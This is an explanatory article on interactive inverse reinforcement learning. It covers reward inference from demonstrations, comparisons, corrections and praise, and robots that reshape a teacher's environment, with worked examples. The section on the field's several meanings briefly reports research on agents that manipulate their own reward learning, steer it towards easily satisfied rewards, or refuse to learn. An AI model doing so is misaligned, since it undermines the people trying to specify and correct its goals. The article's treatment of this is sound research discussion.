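# Interactive inverse reinforcement learning: how a robot learns human values from a teacher

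## Rewards, inference from behaviour, and why watching is not enough

Interactive inverse reinforcement learning (interactive IRL) is a field of machine learning that studies how a robot can learn what a person wants while the two act together. The robot may be a physical machine or software. It starts without knowing the person's goals and infers them from what the person does. The person therefore serves as the teacher, even if she does not intend to teach. Because both act in the same surroundings, the robot's actions also affect what the person does next.

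The field grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which an algorithm observes someone's behaviour and infers the goals behind it. Most of the field's mathematics comes from IRL, so this section begins with learning from observation alone and then explains its limits.

### Tasks as Markov decision processes

Researchers in both fields describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after each action. It also has a reward function that assigns a number to each state or action, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

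For example, suppose the teacher is in a hallway five tiles long, with a tea tray at tile 1 and a coffee machine at tile 5. She starts on tile 3. The tiles are the states, and her actions are a step left and a step right. A step towards the wall at either end leaves her where she is. She wants coffee, so every step that ends at tile 5 earns a reward of 1, every other step earns 0, and γ is 0.9.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of a state under a policy as the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onwards. The Q-value of an action is the same sum with the first action fixed in advance. For someone who acts as well as possible after that first action, it obeys a simple recursion:

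Q(s, a) = reward now + γ × (expected Q-value of the best action in the next state)

At tile 5 the teacher can collect 1 at every step forever, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Stepping right from tile 4 earns 1 immediately and the same rewards afterwards, so tile 4 is also worth 10. Tile 3 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and tile 2 is worth 8.1. At tile 3, stepping right therefore has a Q-value of 9, and stepping left 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. Stepping left lowers her return by 1.71 because she has to walk back.

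### From behaviour back to rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward function. The proposal to infer the reward function from a policy is usually credited to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, but the question is older. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the cost function the controller was minimising, and to economists who tried in the 1970s to infer utility functions from people's choices.

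Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, developed algorithms for determining the reward function that an actor is optimising from measurements of its behaviour over time. They argued for learning the reward function rather than copying the behaviour because the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). If somebody moves the coffee machine to the other end of the hallway, a copied policy of stepping right becomes useless, but a robot that knows the teacher wants coffee can still work out where she will go.

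The same behaviour can fit many reward functions. Suppose the teacher walks right twice and stays at tile 5. A reward of 1 for coffee explains this, and so does a reward of 10, which multiplies every Q-value by ten without changing their order. Adding a constant c to every reward also preserves the order, because it raises every Q-value by c/(1 − γ), here 10c. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because all actions are then equally good.

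Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the two harmless changes just described positive linear scaling and constant shift. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) adds a less obvious one, potential shaping, which assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the discounted total along any path, the Φ that one step adds cancels the Φ that the next step subtracts, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which no action can change. A robot that optimised any of these variants would act just as it would under the original reward. The zero reward is different, because it would give the robot no reason to choose one action over another.

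Ng and Russell described the whole set of explanations exactly. Suppose the teacher takes action a₁ in every state. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, and P for a table of transition probabilities under a given action. Then a₁ is optimal everywhere if and only if, for every other action a,

(P for a₁ − P for a) × (I − γ P for a₁)⁻¹ × R ≥ 0 in every entry.

The inverse matrix times R gives the value of each state for someone who always takes a₁. The bracket on the left is the difference between where a₁ leads and where a leads. So the condition only requires that a₁ lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those the alternatives lead to. R = 0 always satisfies the condition, and so does the sum of any two reward functions that satisfy it. Later work calls the set of reward functions that fit the evidence the feasible set.

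To choose one member of that set, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that make the observed action better than the next-best one by as much as possible, and that are zero in most states. These preferences make the problem solvable by linear programming, but they give the robot no new information about the teacher. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a well-chosen reward does better than an arbitrary feasible one, and that this better choice may lie outside the feasible set.

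### Noisy choices and the Bayesian update

People also make mistakes. If the robot assumes a faultless teacher, a single absent-minded step to the left is enough to rule out coffee for good. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann-rational teacher, who picks better actions more often but not always:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / (sum of exp(β Q(s, b; θ)) over all actions b)

Here θ is the reward parameter, the unknown that identifies the teacher's reward function among a set of candidates. The rationality parameter β measures how reliable she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she stops making mistakes. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, point out that economists and cognitive scientists use the same rule.

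With this formula a robot can apply Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior probability for each candidate θ, multiplies it by the probability of the observed action under that θ, and rescales so that the results add up to one:

P(θ | s, a) ∝ P(a | s, θ) × P(θ)

Suppose the candidates in the hallway are "coffee" and "tea", each with a prior of 0.5, and β = 1. The teacher steps right from tile 3. If she wants coffee, the two Q-values are 9 and 7.29, so the probability of a step right is 1/(1 + exp(−1.71)), about 0.847. If she wants tea, the hallway is a mirror image and the probability is 0.153. The posterior for coffee is then 0.5 × 0.847 / (0.5 × 0.847 + 0.5 × 0.153) = 0.847. She steps right again, from tile 4 to tile 5, which has probability 0.870 under coffee and 0.177 under tea. The posterior for coffee rises to about 0.965.

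How much the robot learns depends heavily on β, which it has not observed. Seeing the first step down the hallway would have moved the posterior only to 0.54 with β = 0.1, but to 0.9998, or near certainty, with β = 5.

The noise also helps the robot learn how much better one action is than another, because a Boltzmann-rational teacher makes frequent mistakes when the difference in Q-value is small and few when it is large. A teacher who never errs would reveal only which action is best. The robot can recover the scale of the rewards from these mistakes if it knows β, but not otherwise, because doubling every reward and halving β gives the same behaviour.

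In either case, the robot still cannot detect a constant shift or potential shaping of the reward, because each changes all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, which cancels in the formula. If two candidate rewards differ only in one of these ways, the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value, however long the robot watches.

Cao and colleagues measured how much of the reward function remains undetermined. Their teacher, who earns a small bonus for keeping her choices random, is closely related to the Boltzmann-rational one. They prove that even if the robot knows her policy perfectly, it can assign any value to each state and still find a reward function that produces exactly that policy. In the hallway, with five tiles and two actions, a reward function on state–action pairs has ten numbers. Knowing the policy gives the robot five numbers, the probability of one of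 the actions on each tile, which leaves five free.

This remaining ambiguity can cause harm when the environment changes. The rewards in Cao and colleagues' family all lead to the same behaviour in the hallway as it stands, but they differ by terms that depend on the hallway's transition probabilities. If those probabilities change, the same rewards can lead to different actions. More footage of the same hallway does not resolve the ambiguity, but seeing the teacher in different surroundings can. A robot that shares her flat can change those surroundings.

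### A spectator and a person who acts as if alone

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of coffee to show what else the classical set-up rules out. They began with a flaw that is easy to fix. A robot that watches people in the morning and adopts the reward it infers will try to get coffee for itself. Instead, the robot should aim to maximise the person's reward, and use what it learns only to improve its estimate of that reward.

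Their other, more fundamental objection is that classical IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as though nobody were watching. But making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make coffee. A helpful person would explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is and explain what to do about a pot left too long on the heating plate. Classical IRL leaves out this teaching, and it also leaves out what the learner might do, such as asking what the button with the steam symbol does or trying to make a cup under guidance and getting it wrong.

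This approach assumes that the robot only watches, so it cannot ask questions, try actions, or change the situation in which the person chooses. It also assumes that the person acts as if alone, without trying to communicate through her actions or considering what the robot already knows. Interaction removes both assumptions, though not always together. A robot that opens doors for somebody in a maze is no longer just watching, even if the person is simply walking to her destination and not trying to teach it. A person may also slow down and exaggerate a movement to help a robot that only records it.

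Dropping the assumptions makes the teacher's behaviour harder to interpret. In the hallway, the robot could read a step to the right as a sign of wanting coffee because the teacher had no other reason to take it. Once she may also be showing the robot something, or using a door it has just opened, the robot needs a model of why she acts that includes the robot itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues addressed this with a game, now often called an assistance game, in which both players receive the same reward and only the human knows what it is.

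### What a reward function leaves out

The robot estimates a function that assigns a number to each state and action. This is much less than the teacher's "values", which is what writers on the subject often say it learns. People do not always act on their values; Evans (2017), for example, describes a person who smokes every week but wishes to quit. The Boltzmann formula treats mistakes as random noise, so the robot interprets a lapse that recurs every week as a preference. Some ordinary wishes also cannot be expressed as a reward for individual states and actions. Suppose the teacher does not mind whether cups go in the left or the right cupboard, as long as the morning cup and the evening cup go in the same one. If "always left" and "always right" are both optimal, then left and right are both optimal at each separate moment, and so is mixing them, which is the one thing she objects to.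 The designer can fix this by including past cup placements in the state, but has to know in advance that they matter. A fixed θ for a single person also cannot represent somebody who changes her mind, or two people in the flat who disagree. A reward function is a workable stand-in for what the teacher values in a task that its designers have described well, but it seems unwise to read more into it.

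### One name for several problems

The term "interactive inverse reinforcement learning" refers to several different formal problems. Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike used it in a 2016 workshop paper, *Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. According to Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, the paper examined the incentives of an agent that learns about its reward function while trying to maximise it, and ways to weaken its incentive to manipulate the learning. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) later listed what can go wrong, including agents that deliberately push the learning process in one direction and agents that refuse to learn.

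Kleine Büning and colleagues meant a more cooperative setting, in which the robot and the human share a reward function that only the human knows. At the start of each episode the robot commits to a policy, the human sees it and responds, and the robot learns from the response. In their maze example, the robot's policy decides which doors are open, so the robot in effect designs the maze, and the human's response then reveals where she wants to go.

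The newest use does not assume a shared reward. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort earlier work into fully cooperative cases, where learner and expert have the same reward, and fully competitive ones, where one's gain is the other's loss. They allow any relation between the two rewards. Their learner knows its own reward and has to infer the expert's, as when a car and a pedestrian with different destinations meet at a junction. The "expert" need not be someone the learner is trying to help. In another example, the expert is an attacker and the learner is a network's defender trying to work out the attacker's target.

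A result proved for one of these problems does not necessarily hold for the others. In all of them, the learner's actions shape the evidence it learns from. Kleine Büning and colleagues treat this as useful, since a robot that chooses the maze can choose an informative one. But Armstrong and Leike saw it as a danger, since an agent that can influence what it will learn about its reward may steer towards a reward that is easy to satisfy.

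## How demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and praise become evidence

A robot that shares a flat with its teacher can learn from watching her walk to the coffee machine. She can also guide its arm through a movement, say which of two routes she prefers, push it away from her laptop, praise it or switch it off. The robot can apply Bayes' rule to all of these signals, but for each one it needs a likelihood, which is the probability that she would give that signal under each candidate reward function.

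### One formula for many signals

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single recipe for these likelihoods. They treat every signal as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody ever listed the options for the teacher. A reward function scores trajectories, meaning whole sequences of states and actions, so it cannot directly score a shove or a sentence. The robot therefore uses a grounding function, ψ, to translate each option into the trajectory it stands for. It then assumes that the teacher is Boltzmann-rational, as in the hallway:

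P(c | θ) = exp(β R(ψ(c); θ)) / (sum of exp(β R(ψ(c′); θ)) over all options c′)

Here c is the option she chose and R is the total reward of a trajectory. If an option stands for several possible trajectories, R is their average reward. The table shows the formula applied to four signals, leaving out θ for brevity.

| Signal | Options | What each option stands for | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating path D | Every path she could have shown | That path | exp(βR(D)) / sum of exp(βR(path)) over all paths |
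| Choosing path A over path B | A and B | That path | exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))) |
| Pushing the robot | Every push she could have given | The planned path, bent by that push | exp(βR(path bent by her push)) / sum of exp(βR(bent path)) over all pushes |
| Pressing "stop" | Stop, or do nothing | The path so far followed by standing still, or the planned path | exp(βR(stopped path)) / (exp(βR(stopped path)) + exp(βR(planned path))) |

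A push moves the robot at one instant, but the teacher presumably cares about more than that instant. The grounding function therefore bends the rest of the planned path smoothly around the displaced point and keeps its two ends fixed. "Stop" is cruder evidence, indicating that standing still is better than carrying on but not what she would have liked instead. The same formula also treats doing nothing as evidence, because it counts as choosing the planned path.

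The formula covers signals that nobody meant to send. Jeon and colleagues give the example of shoes lined up at an entrance. Somebody took the trouble to arrange them, so a robot can infer that people there want them tidy. The formula also helps a robot interpret instructions. A robot told to stay out of the water could comply by never moving, but a teacher who wanted that would have said so. The formula accounts for this because its options include the other sentences she could have used.

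### One answer, worked through

Suppose the robot carries coffee from the machine to the teacher's desk. Its reward function has two features, the number of tiles it crosses and the number of those tiles beside her open laptop. The reward parameter θ is a pair of weights, one per feature, and a route's reward is the weighted sum of its features. Route A crosses 4 tiles, 2 of them beside the laptop. Route B crosses 7 tiles, none of them beside the laptop.

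The robot considers two candidates, each with a prior of 0.5. A "hurried" teacher has weights (−1, −0.5), which give route A a reward of −5 and route B −7. A "careful" teacher has weights (−0.5, −2), which give A −6 and B −3.5. The robot asks which route she prefers, and she picks B. With β = 1, the likelihoods are

P(B | hurried) = 1 / (1 + exp(2)) = 0.119

P(B | careful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2.5)) = 0.924

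The posterior for "careful" is 0.924 / (0.924 + 0.119), or about 0.89.

Suppose there is also a route C, which crosses 5 tiles, 1 of them beside the laptop, and she demonstrates route B instead of answering a question. Because she passed over two alternatives, the posterior rises slightly further, to 0.90. But the robot has to guess which alternatives she had. If a delivery box blocks A and C and the robot has not noticed, its posterior will still rise to 0.90, although she had no choice and her demonstration carries no information about θ.

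The robot combines several signals by multiplying their likelihoods. This assumes the signals are independent given θ, which is doubtful if the teacher changes how she teaches as she goes.

### Choosing the next question

A robot that asks questions can choose ones with informative answers. A common measure is expected information gain:

expected gain = H(answer) − (average over θ of H(answer | θ))

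H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the teacher will say, and the second is the teacher's own uncertainty about her answer. In the route question, the robot gives answer B a probability of 0.52, so the first term is almost 1 bit. The teacher's uncertainty is 0.53 bits if she is hurried and 0.39 if she is careful, which averages 0.46. The robot therefore expects to gain about 0.54 bits of information from the question.

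The second term penalises questions that the teacher cannot answer. In *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) compared information gain with an older method, volume removal, which looks for questions whose answers are all equally likely. They proved that a question offering two identical trajectories gets the best possible score under volume removal, even though the robot learns nothing from the answer, while the same question scores zero under information gain.

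They then tested both methods on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a physical Fetch robot arm. In each task, participants saw 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced which question. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from their answers to those questions.

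The robot in these experiments plans only one question ahead, because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general. Bıyık and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop. The robot subtracts a penalty for asking each question from that question's expected gain, and stops once the result is negative for every question.

### Demonstrations first, then questions

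The answer to a two-way comparison can give the robot at most one bit of information, while a demonstration can give it much more. But a demonstration is harder to provide, and it may misrepresent what the teacher wants. For example, Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do.

One approach is to start with a demonstration and refine the result with questions. In simulated driving, one demonstration and 10 questions brought the robot as close to the true weights as 30 questions alone. More demonstrations did not always help. In a simulated reaching task, the robot learned more slowly when it started with three demonstrations than when it started with one. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of giving good demonstrations in that task.

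They also offer a proof that starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as starting with questions, since a robot that has seen a demonstration can ask more informative questions. The argument is sound for a single question but looks weaker for a series, because choosing the best question at each step does not guarantee the best series. In simulations, demonstrating first was consistently but only slightly better.

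In a study with the physical Fetch arm, 15 people trained the robot to reach a goal while keeping low and avoiding a block. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. They judged that the robot did the task better when trained with questions, and they preferred training it that way. When trained only on demonstrations, the robot often learned to avoid the block so strongly that it did not reach for the goal.

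However, people did not find the mixed method easier. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, so generating all 15 added more than eleven minutes. The study also used the older volume-removal questions, which one participant complained were hard to understand.

### Choosing the type of question

Other early systems fixed the type of guidance in advance. In Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues' *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the teacher demonstrates the whole task once or twice, divides it into subtasks, and then demonstrates only those that the robot fails. In Cui and Niekum's *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018), the robot proposes a trajectory and the teacher divides it into good and bad segments. The likelihood of a "good" label on an action is the action's Boltzmann probability, and the likelihood of a "bad" label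 is one minus that. Cui and Niekum tested the method only in simulation.

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) lets the robot choose the type of question as well. It finds the most informative question of each of four types (demonstration, correction, comparison, and a yes-or-no verdict on one trajectory) and asks the best of the four. It can also account for the teacher's effort by dividing each question's information gain by the logarithm of an effort score. In the paper's tests, the scores were 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a verdict.

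INQUIRE was tested in four simulated domains: estimating a set of weights directly, controlling a linear system, landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza. In the last three, when all types of feedback were assumed to take the teacher equal effort, the robot asked for a demonstration first and then mostly for comparisons. Jeon and colleagues found the same order in their own simulations. In INQUIRE's first domain, which did not allow demonstrations, the robot asked for 14 to 18 corrections before switching to comparisons. When the effort differed by type, it asked for more verdicts, which took the teacher little effort.

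On average across all the domains, INQUIRE learned better than robots limited to one type of question and better than a method that always asks for three demonstrations first. The advantage was clearest when the robot had to ask every question from the same starting position, where a second demonstration would largely repeat the first.

All the answers came from a simulated teacher that always gave the best answer it could find. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that real mistakes would affect the types of feedback differently. A slightly clumsy demonstration is still roughly right, but a mistaken "no" means the opposite of what the teacher intended. How the robot represents rewards also matters. *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) extended INQUIRE to three kinds of reward function and found in simulation that a robot typically learned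 best when it used the same kind as its teacher.

### What people use rewards for

The simplest signal seems to be a number. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot receives a reward for what it has just done, so a person might be able to supply that reward by pressing a "good" or "bad" button. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested whether people use such a button the way the algorithm assumes.

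Eighteen people trained Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, mix them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. At any moment a participant could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1, either in general or for a particular object. The instructions described these rewards as feedback. All but one participant taught Sophie the task, but their rewards departed from the assumptions in several ways.

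Many people rewarded things that Sophie had not done yet. Fifteen of the 18 gave positive rewards to the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. No correct step could have earned such a reward, so the researchers interpret it as a hint to pick the object up. The game's instructions may have encouraged this by telling people that clicking an object meant their message was about it. But Sophie's algorithm treated the hint as praise for her latest action.

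On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive, and most participants gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still making frequent mistakes. Some participants believed that she would learn better from encouragement. The researchers suggest that people may also have given up on negative rewards because Sophie did not visibly react to them.

People also changed their behaviour as they learned how Sophie worked. The researchers had expected feedback to decline, but the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training. In interviews, participants said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. Many tried rewarding particular objects but stopped when they correctly concluded that it seemed to make no difference, as the algorithm ignored which object they had clicked.

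### When feedback depends on the robot's skill

Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people reward a learner for doing better than they expected, and punish it for doing worse. Their formula can represent this if praise stands for what the robot did, and criticism for what the teacher expected it to do:

P(praise | θ) = exp(βR(done)) / (exp(βR(done)) + exp(βR(expected)))

Suppose the teacher values a coffee spill at 0, a slow, clean delivery at 2 and a quick, clean delivery at 4, with β = 1. In the first week she expects a spill, so she praises a slow, clean delivery with probability 0.88. A month later she expects a quick, clean delivery, and the probability falls to 0.12. If the robot took her feedback as a direct measure of reward, it would average the early praise and the later criticism and conclude that slow, clean deliveries are worth almost nothing. If it used the formula, it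 would treat each response as a comparison with what she expected, and the same reward function would fit both.

In between, the robot at some point does exactly what the teacher expects. Praise and criticism are then equally likely under every candidate θ, so neither is evidence about θ. The formula also requires the robot to know what she expected, which it cannot observe.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, found a similar dependence in physical corrections. Sixty people each supervised a Kinova arm through 64 attempts to place coloured shapes in matching holes, and pushed it onto the right course when they chose to. Without corrections, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and 25% for the rest. Participants believed the arm was learning from them, but it was following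 a script, so their corrections could not change its skill.

When the arm moved in a direct or a deliberately clear way, people corrected the skilled arm earlier than the unskilled one. The researchers had expected people to trust the skilled arm and step in later. With direct movements, people corrected the skilled arm with 14% of its path left on average, and the unskilled one with 5% left. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. If so, a robot that assumes people have a fixed tolerance for errors will misjudge how serious an error was.

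The paper also reports that people missed 11% of the unskilled arm's failures but only 3% of the skilled arm's. These figures are inconsistent with the study's design. The unskilled arm was due to fail 48 times and succeed 16 times, so if people missed 11% of the failures, about a quarter of the attempts they left alone would have been failures, but the paper reports 4%. The numbers do fit if the labels of these two measures were swapped. People would then have missed about 4% of the unskilled arm's failures and 7% of the skilled arm's, which reverses the finding. The result on timing does not depend on these figures.

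### Adding words to a push

A push often changes several features at once. A driver who steers away from a traffic cone also leaves the centre of the lane, and a robot that sees only the steering may conclude that she dislikes the centre of the lane. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine the push with what the person says at the time. One language model picks out the features that the remark is about. A second estimates how much the weight of each should change, and how confident it is. For each feature, the robot then updates its weight by

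change = (σ² × ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

Here ΔΦ is the push's effect on the feature, μ is the change suggested by the words, and σ² is the uncertainty about the words. Λ measures how strongly the robot resists changing its current weight, and is large for features the remark was not about. With Λ = 1, a clear remark with σ² = 0.25 makes the change 0.2ΔΦ + 0.8μ, so the robot relies mainly on the words. A vague remark with σ² = 4 makes the change 0.8ΔΦ + 0.2μ, so it relies mainly on the push.

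In a pilot study, 12 expert users corrected a Franka robot arm with a 3D mouse and spoken remarks. The robot's estimates were more accurate when it used both than when it used pushes alone. Fifteen non-experts then used a driving simulator with a steering wheel. The method that combined pushes and remarks learned more accurate weights than either pushes alone or a version that left the push out of the update. Participants preferred it to both alternatives but did not find it significantly easier to use.

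The version without the push had done about as well as the full method in simulation, where the remarks referred directly to features such as cones. Real drivers said things like "move to the right lane", which does not correspond to any one feature. In both studies, the researchers showed participants the behaviour to teach, so the results show how well the robot recovers an assigned goal rather than the participants' own preferences.

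Each of these methods can only adjust the weights of features that the robot already has. If the robot has no feature for "beside the laptop", it will attribute the teacher's pushes to something else. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken or written corrections to change the list of features. A language model can add a missing feature, broaden one that is too specific or hide one that is irrelevant. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. The researchers evaluated the method in simulated navigation, on tabletop tasks with a Franka arm, and in a study that used people's corrections and demonstrations on a real robot.

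### When a person steps in

The timing of a correction is also evidence. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turn each correction into two sets of comparisons, neither of which assumes that the correction was ideal. The first assumes that, in the teacher's view, the robot's behaviour was getting worse until she stepped in, so each moment before the correction is better than the next. The second assumes that the corrected movement is better at each stage than the one it replaced.

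They tested this on 876 corrections that 120 people had made to a physical Kinova arm. The comparisons from after the intervention were especially good for working out where the person wanted the object to go. Those from before it were better for predicting when the person would intervene, with an average error of about a second. A model that used both sets did well on both tasks, including for people whose corrections were not in its training data, but on neither task was it significantly better than a model that used only the best set.

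The researchers worked from recordings and have not yet used the learned values to control a robot. The 2025 experiment suggests that people hold a skilled robot to a stricter standard. If so, the timing of their corrections will shift as the robot improves, and a model fitted to these recordings would have to account for that shift.

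## How the robot learns more by changing the teacher's situation

A robot can also learn without asking the teacher questions, by changing the situation she acts in. If it holds some doors open and leaves others shut, she chooses her route from options the robot has arranged. Kleine Büning and colleagues worked out the mathematics of this for a robot and a teacher who share the same reward function.

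### A new problem for each robot policy

The model is an MDP with two players. In each state s, the robot takes an action a and the teacher takes an action b at the same time, and the next state depends on both actions. Both players know the transition probabilities, but only the teacher knows the reward r(s) of each state. The robot never sees the rewards that the pair earns.

In each episode, the robot commits to a policy π¹, the teacher responds with her own policy π², and both follow their policies until the episode ends. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the robot as the leader and the teacher as the follower.

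Once the robot has committed, it is effectively part of the teacher's surroundings. The chance that her action b leads from s to s′ is now an average over the robot's actions:

P(s′ | s, b, π¹) = sum of π¹(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b) over all robot actions a

Once the robot commits to a policy, the teacher faces an ordinary single-person MDP. If the robot commits to a different policy, the states and rewards stay the same but the transitions change, so she has a different problem to solve. The robot can use this to reduce the ambiguity of classical IRL, much of which comes from watching the teacher in a single environment. This works only if both players' actions affect the transitions. If the robot's actions had no effect, the teacher would face the same problem under every policy, and if hers had no effect, her choices would provide no evidence about r.

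The main theoretical results assume that the robot sees the teacher's entire response, including what she would do in states she never reaches. This assumption is realistic only if episodes are long or the robot repeats the same policy many times. In a second version of the model, the robot sees only what happens during the episode.

### What each response rules out

Suppose the teacher always responds optimally. Let P be the table of transition probabilities when she follows π², and P_b the table when she takes action b in every state, with the robot following π¹ in both cases. The values of the states, V, satisfy V = r + γPV, which gives V = (I − γP)⁻¹r. Her response is optimal if she could not do better in any state by taking some other action b once and then returning to π²:

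r + γPV ≥ r + γP_bV in every entry, for every action b

Cancelling r and γ and substituting for V gives

(P − P_b) × (I − γP)⁻¹ × r ≥ 0 in every entry, for every action b

This is Ng and Russell's condition with the robot's policy built into the transition tables. The robot knows every term except r, so the condition gives one linear inequality in the unknown rewards for each state and each action the teacher did not choose there. After several episodes, the feasible set contains only the reward functions that satisfy the inequalities from every episode.

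A small example shows why varying the environment helps. Suppose there are two goals, A and B, which give the teacher positive rewards r_A and r_B on arrival. Every other state gives a reward of 0, and the episode ends when she reaches a goal. The discount factor is 0.9, so each extra step makes a goal worth 10% less to her. The robot can change her distance to each goal by opening and closing doors, and it sees only which goal she picks.

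In the first episode, A is 1 step away and B is 2, and the teacher picks A, so the ratio r_A/r_B is at least 0.9. The robot would learn nothing more by repeating this episode, so it sets up a new one with A 3 steps away and B only 1. This time she picks B, so r_B ≥ 0.9² × r_A, and the ratio is at most 1/0.81, or about 1.23.

The robot can narrow the range further. If both goals are 1 step away and she picks A, the ratio is at least 1. If A is then 2 steps away and B is 1, and she picks B, the ratio is at most 1/0.9, or 1.11. Changing distances by whole steps can't narrow the range any more, because it only tests the ratio against powers of 0.9, and none lies between 1 and 1.11. The robot needs finer control over the transitions. For example, it could open the door to A at random, with probability 0.8 at each step. A one-step trip to A would then be worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.976 times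 r_A, and comparing it with a one-step trip to B would test the ratio against 1.025.

### When a single response is enough

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that one response from the teacher can be enough if the robot has complete control over the transitions. Suppose the robot can give the teacher any transition probabilities, and she responds optimally. Then for any true reward function r*, there is a robot policy for which her response leaves only the functions λ₁r* + λ₂ in the feasible set, where λ₁ ≥ 0 and λ₂ is any constant. These functions are called positive affine transformations of r*. Except when λ₁ = 0, which makes the reward constant, they differ from r* only by the harmless scaling and shift described earlier.

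The proof constructs the required environment, and an example with three states shows how. Suppose their true rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and the teacher has two actions. The first takes her to each state with probability 1/3, so the reward of the next state is 4/3 on average. If she always takes this action, her expected reward after the next state is the same wherever she lands, so she only needs to compare the rewards of the next state. The robot sets up the second action as follows.

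| Current state | Chances that the second action leads to states 1, 2 and 3 | Average next reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/9, 6/9, 2/9 | 4/3 |
| 2 | 5/9, 0, 4/9 | 4/3 |
| 3 | 6/10, 4/10, 0 | 2/5 |

The first action is optimal in every state, although it ties with the second in states 1 and 2. If the teacher always takes it, her choice in state 1 implies that 2r₁ − 3r₂ + r₃ ≥ 0, and her choice in state 2 implies that the same expression is ≤ 0. The expression must therefore equal 0, so the gap between r₂ and r₃ is twice the gap between r₁ and r₂. Her choice in state 3 then shows that the rewards rise from state 1 to state 3, which leaves only their scale and an additive constant unknown.

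The researchers call the assumption of complete control "very strong". A robot in a flat, for example, cannot offer its teacher an action that takes her to every spot in the building with equal probability. The construction also depends on how she breaks ties. If she had taken the second action in state 1, the inequalities from states 1 and 2 would have been identical, leaving a much larger feasible set. The robot also has to know r* to design the environment that reveals it. In practice, the robot can use the theorem to check a guess. It builds the environment designed for that guess and sees whether the teacher's response leaves only the guess and its affine transformations feasible.

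The robot does not always need this much precision. Many other reward functions may lead to the same best joint policy, and any of them is enough to help the teacher in this task.

### Learning while helping

Kleine Büning and colleagues' algorithm for an optimal teacher looks for a reward function that is good enough in this sense. It considers only reward functions whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. This loses nothing, because every reward function has a positive affine transformation of this kind. Each episode has four steps:

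1. The robot commits to a policy and observes the teacher's full response.
2. It adds the inequalities from this response to those from earlier episodes.
3. It draws a random weight for each state and uses linear programming to find the feasible reward function with the largest weighted sum. If the result is the constant reward, it draws new weights.
4. It computes the best joint policy for that reward function, and commits to its own half of that policy in the next episode.

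The fourth step works because an optimal teacher will respond with the other half of the joint policy, or with something equally good.

The researchers measure performance by regret, which for one episode is the expected reward of the best commitment minus that of the commitment the robot made. They prove that the algorithm is "no-regret", meaning average regret per episode converges to zero with probability 1. The proof assumes that the robot sees the teacher's full policy, that she responds optimally, and that she chooses at random between equally good responses. It also assumes that whenever the robot's guess leads to a joint policy that is not the best one, at least one of the teacher's optimal responses is inconsistent with the guess, so the mistake can be detected.

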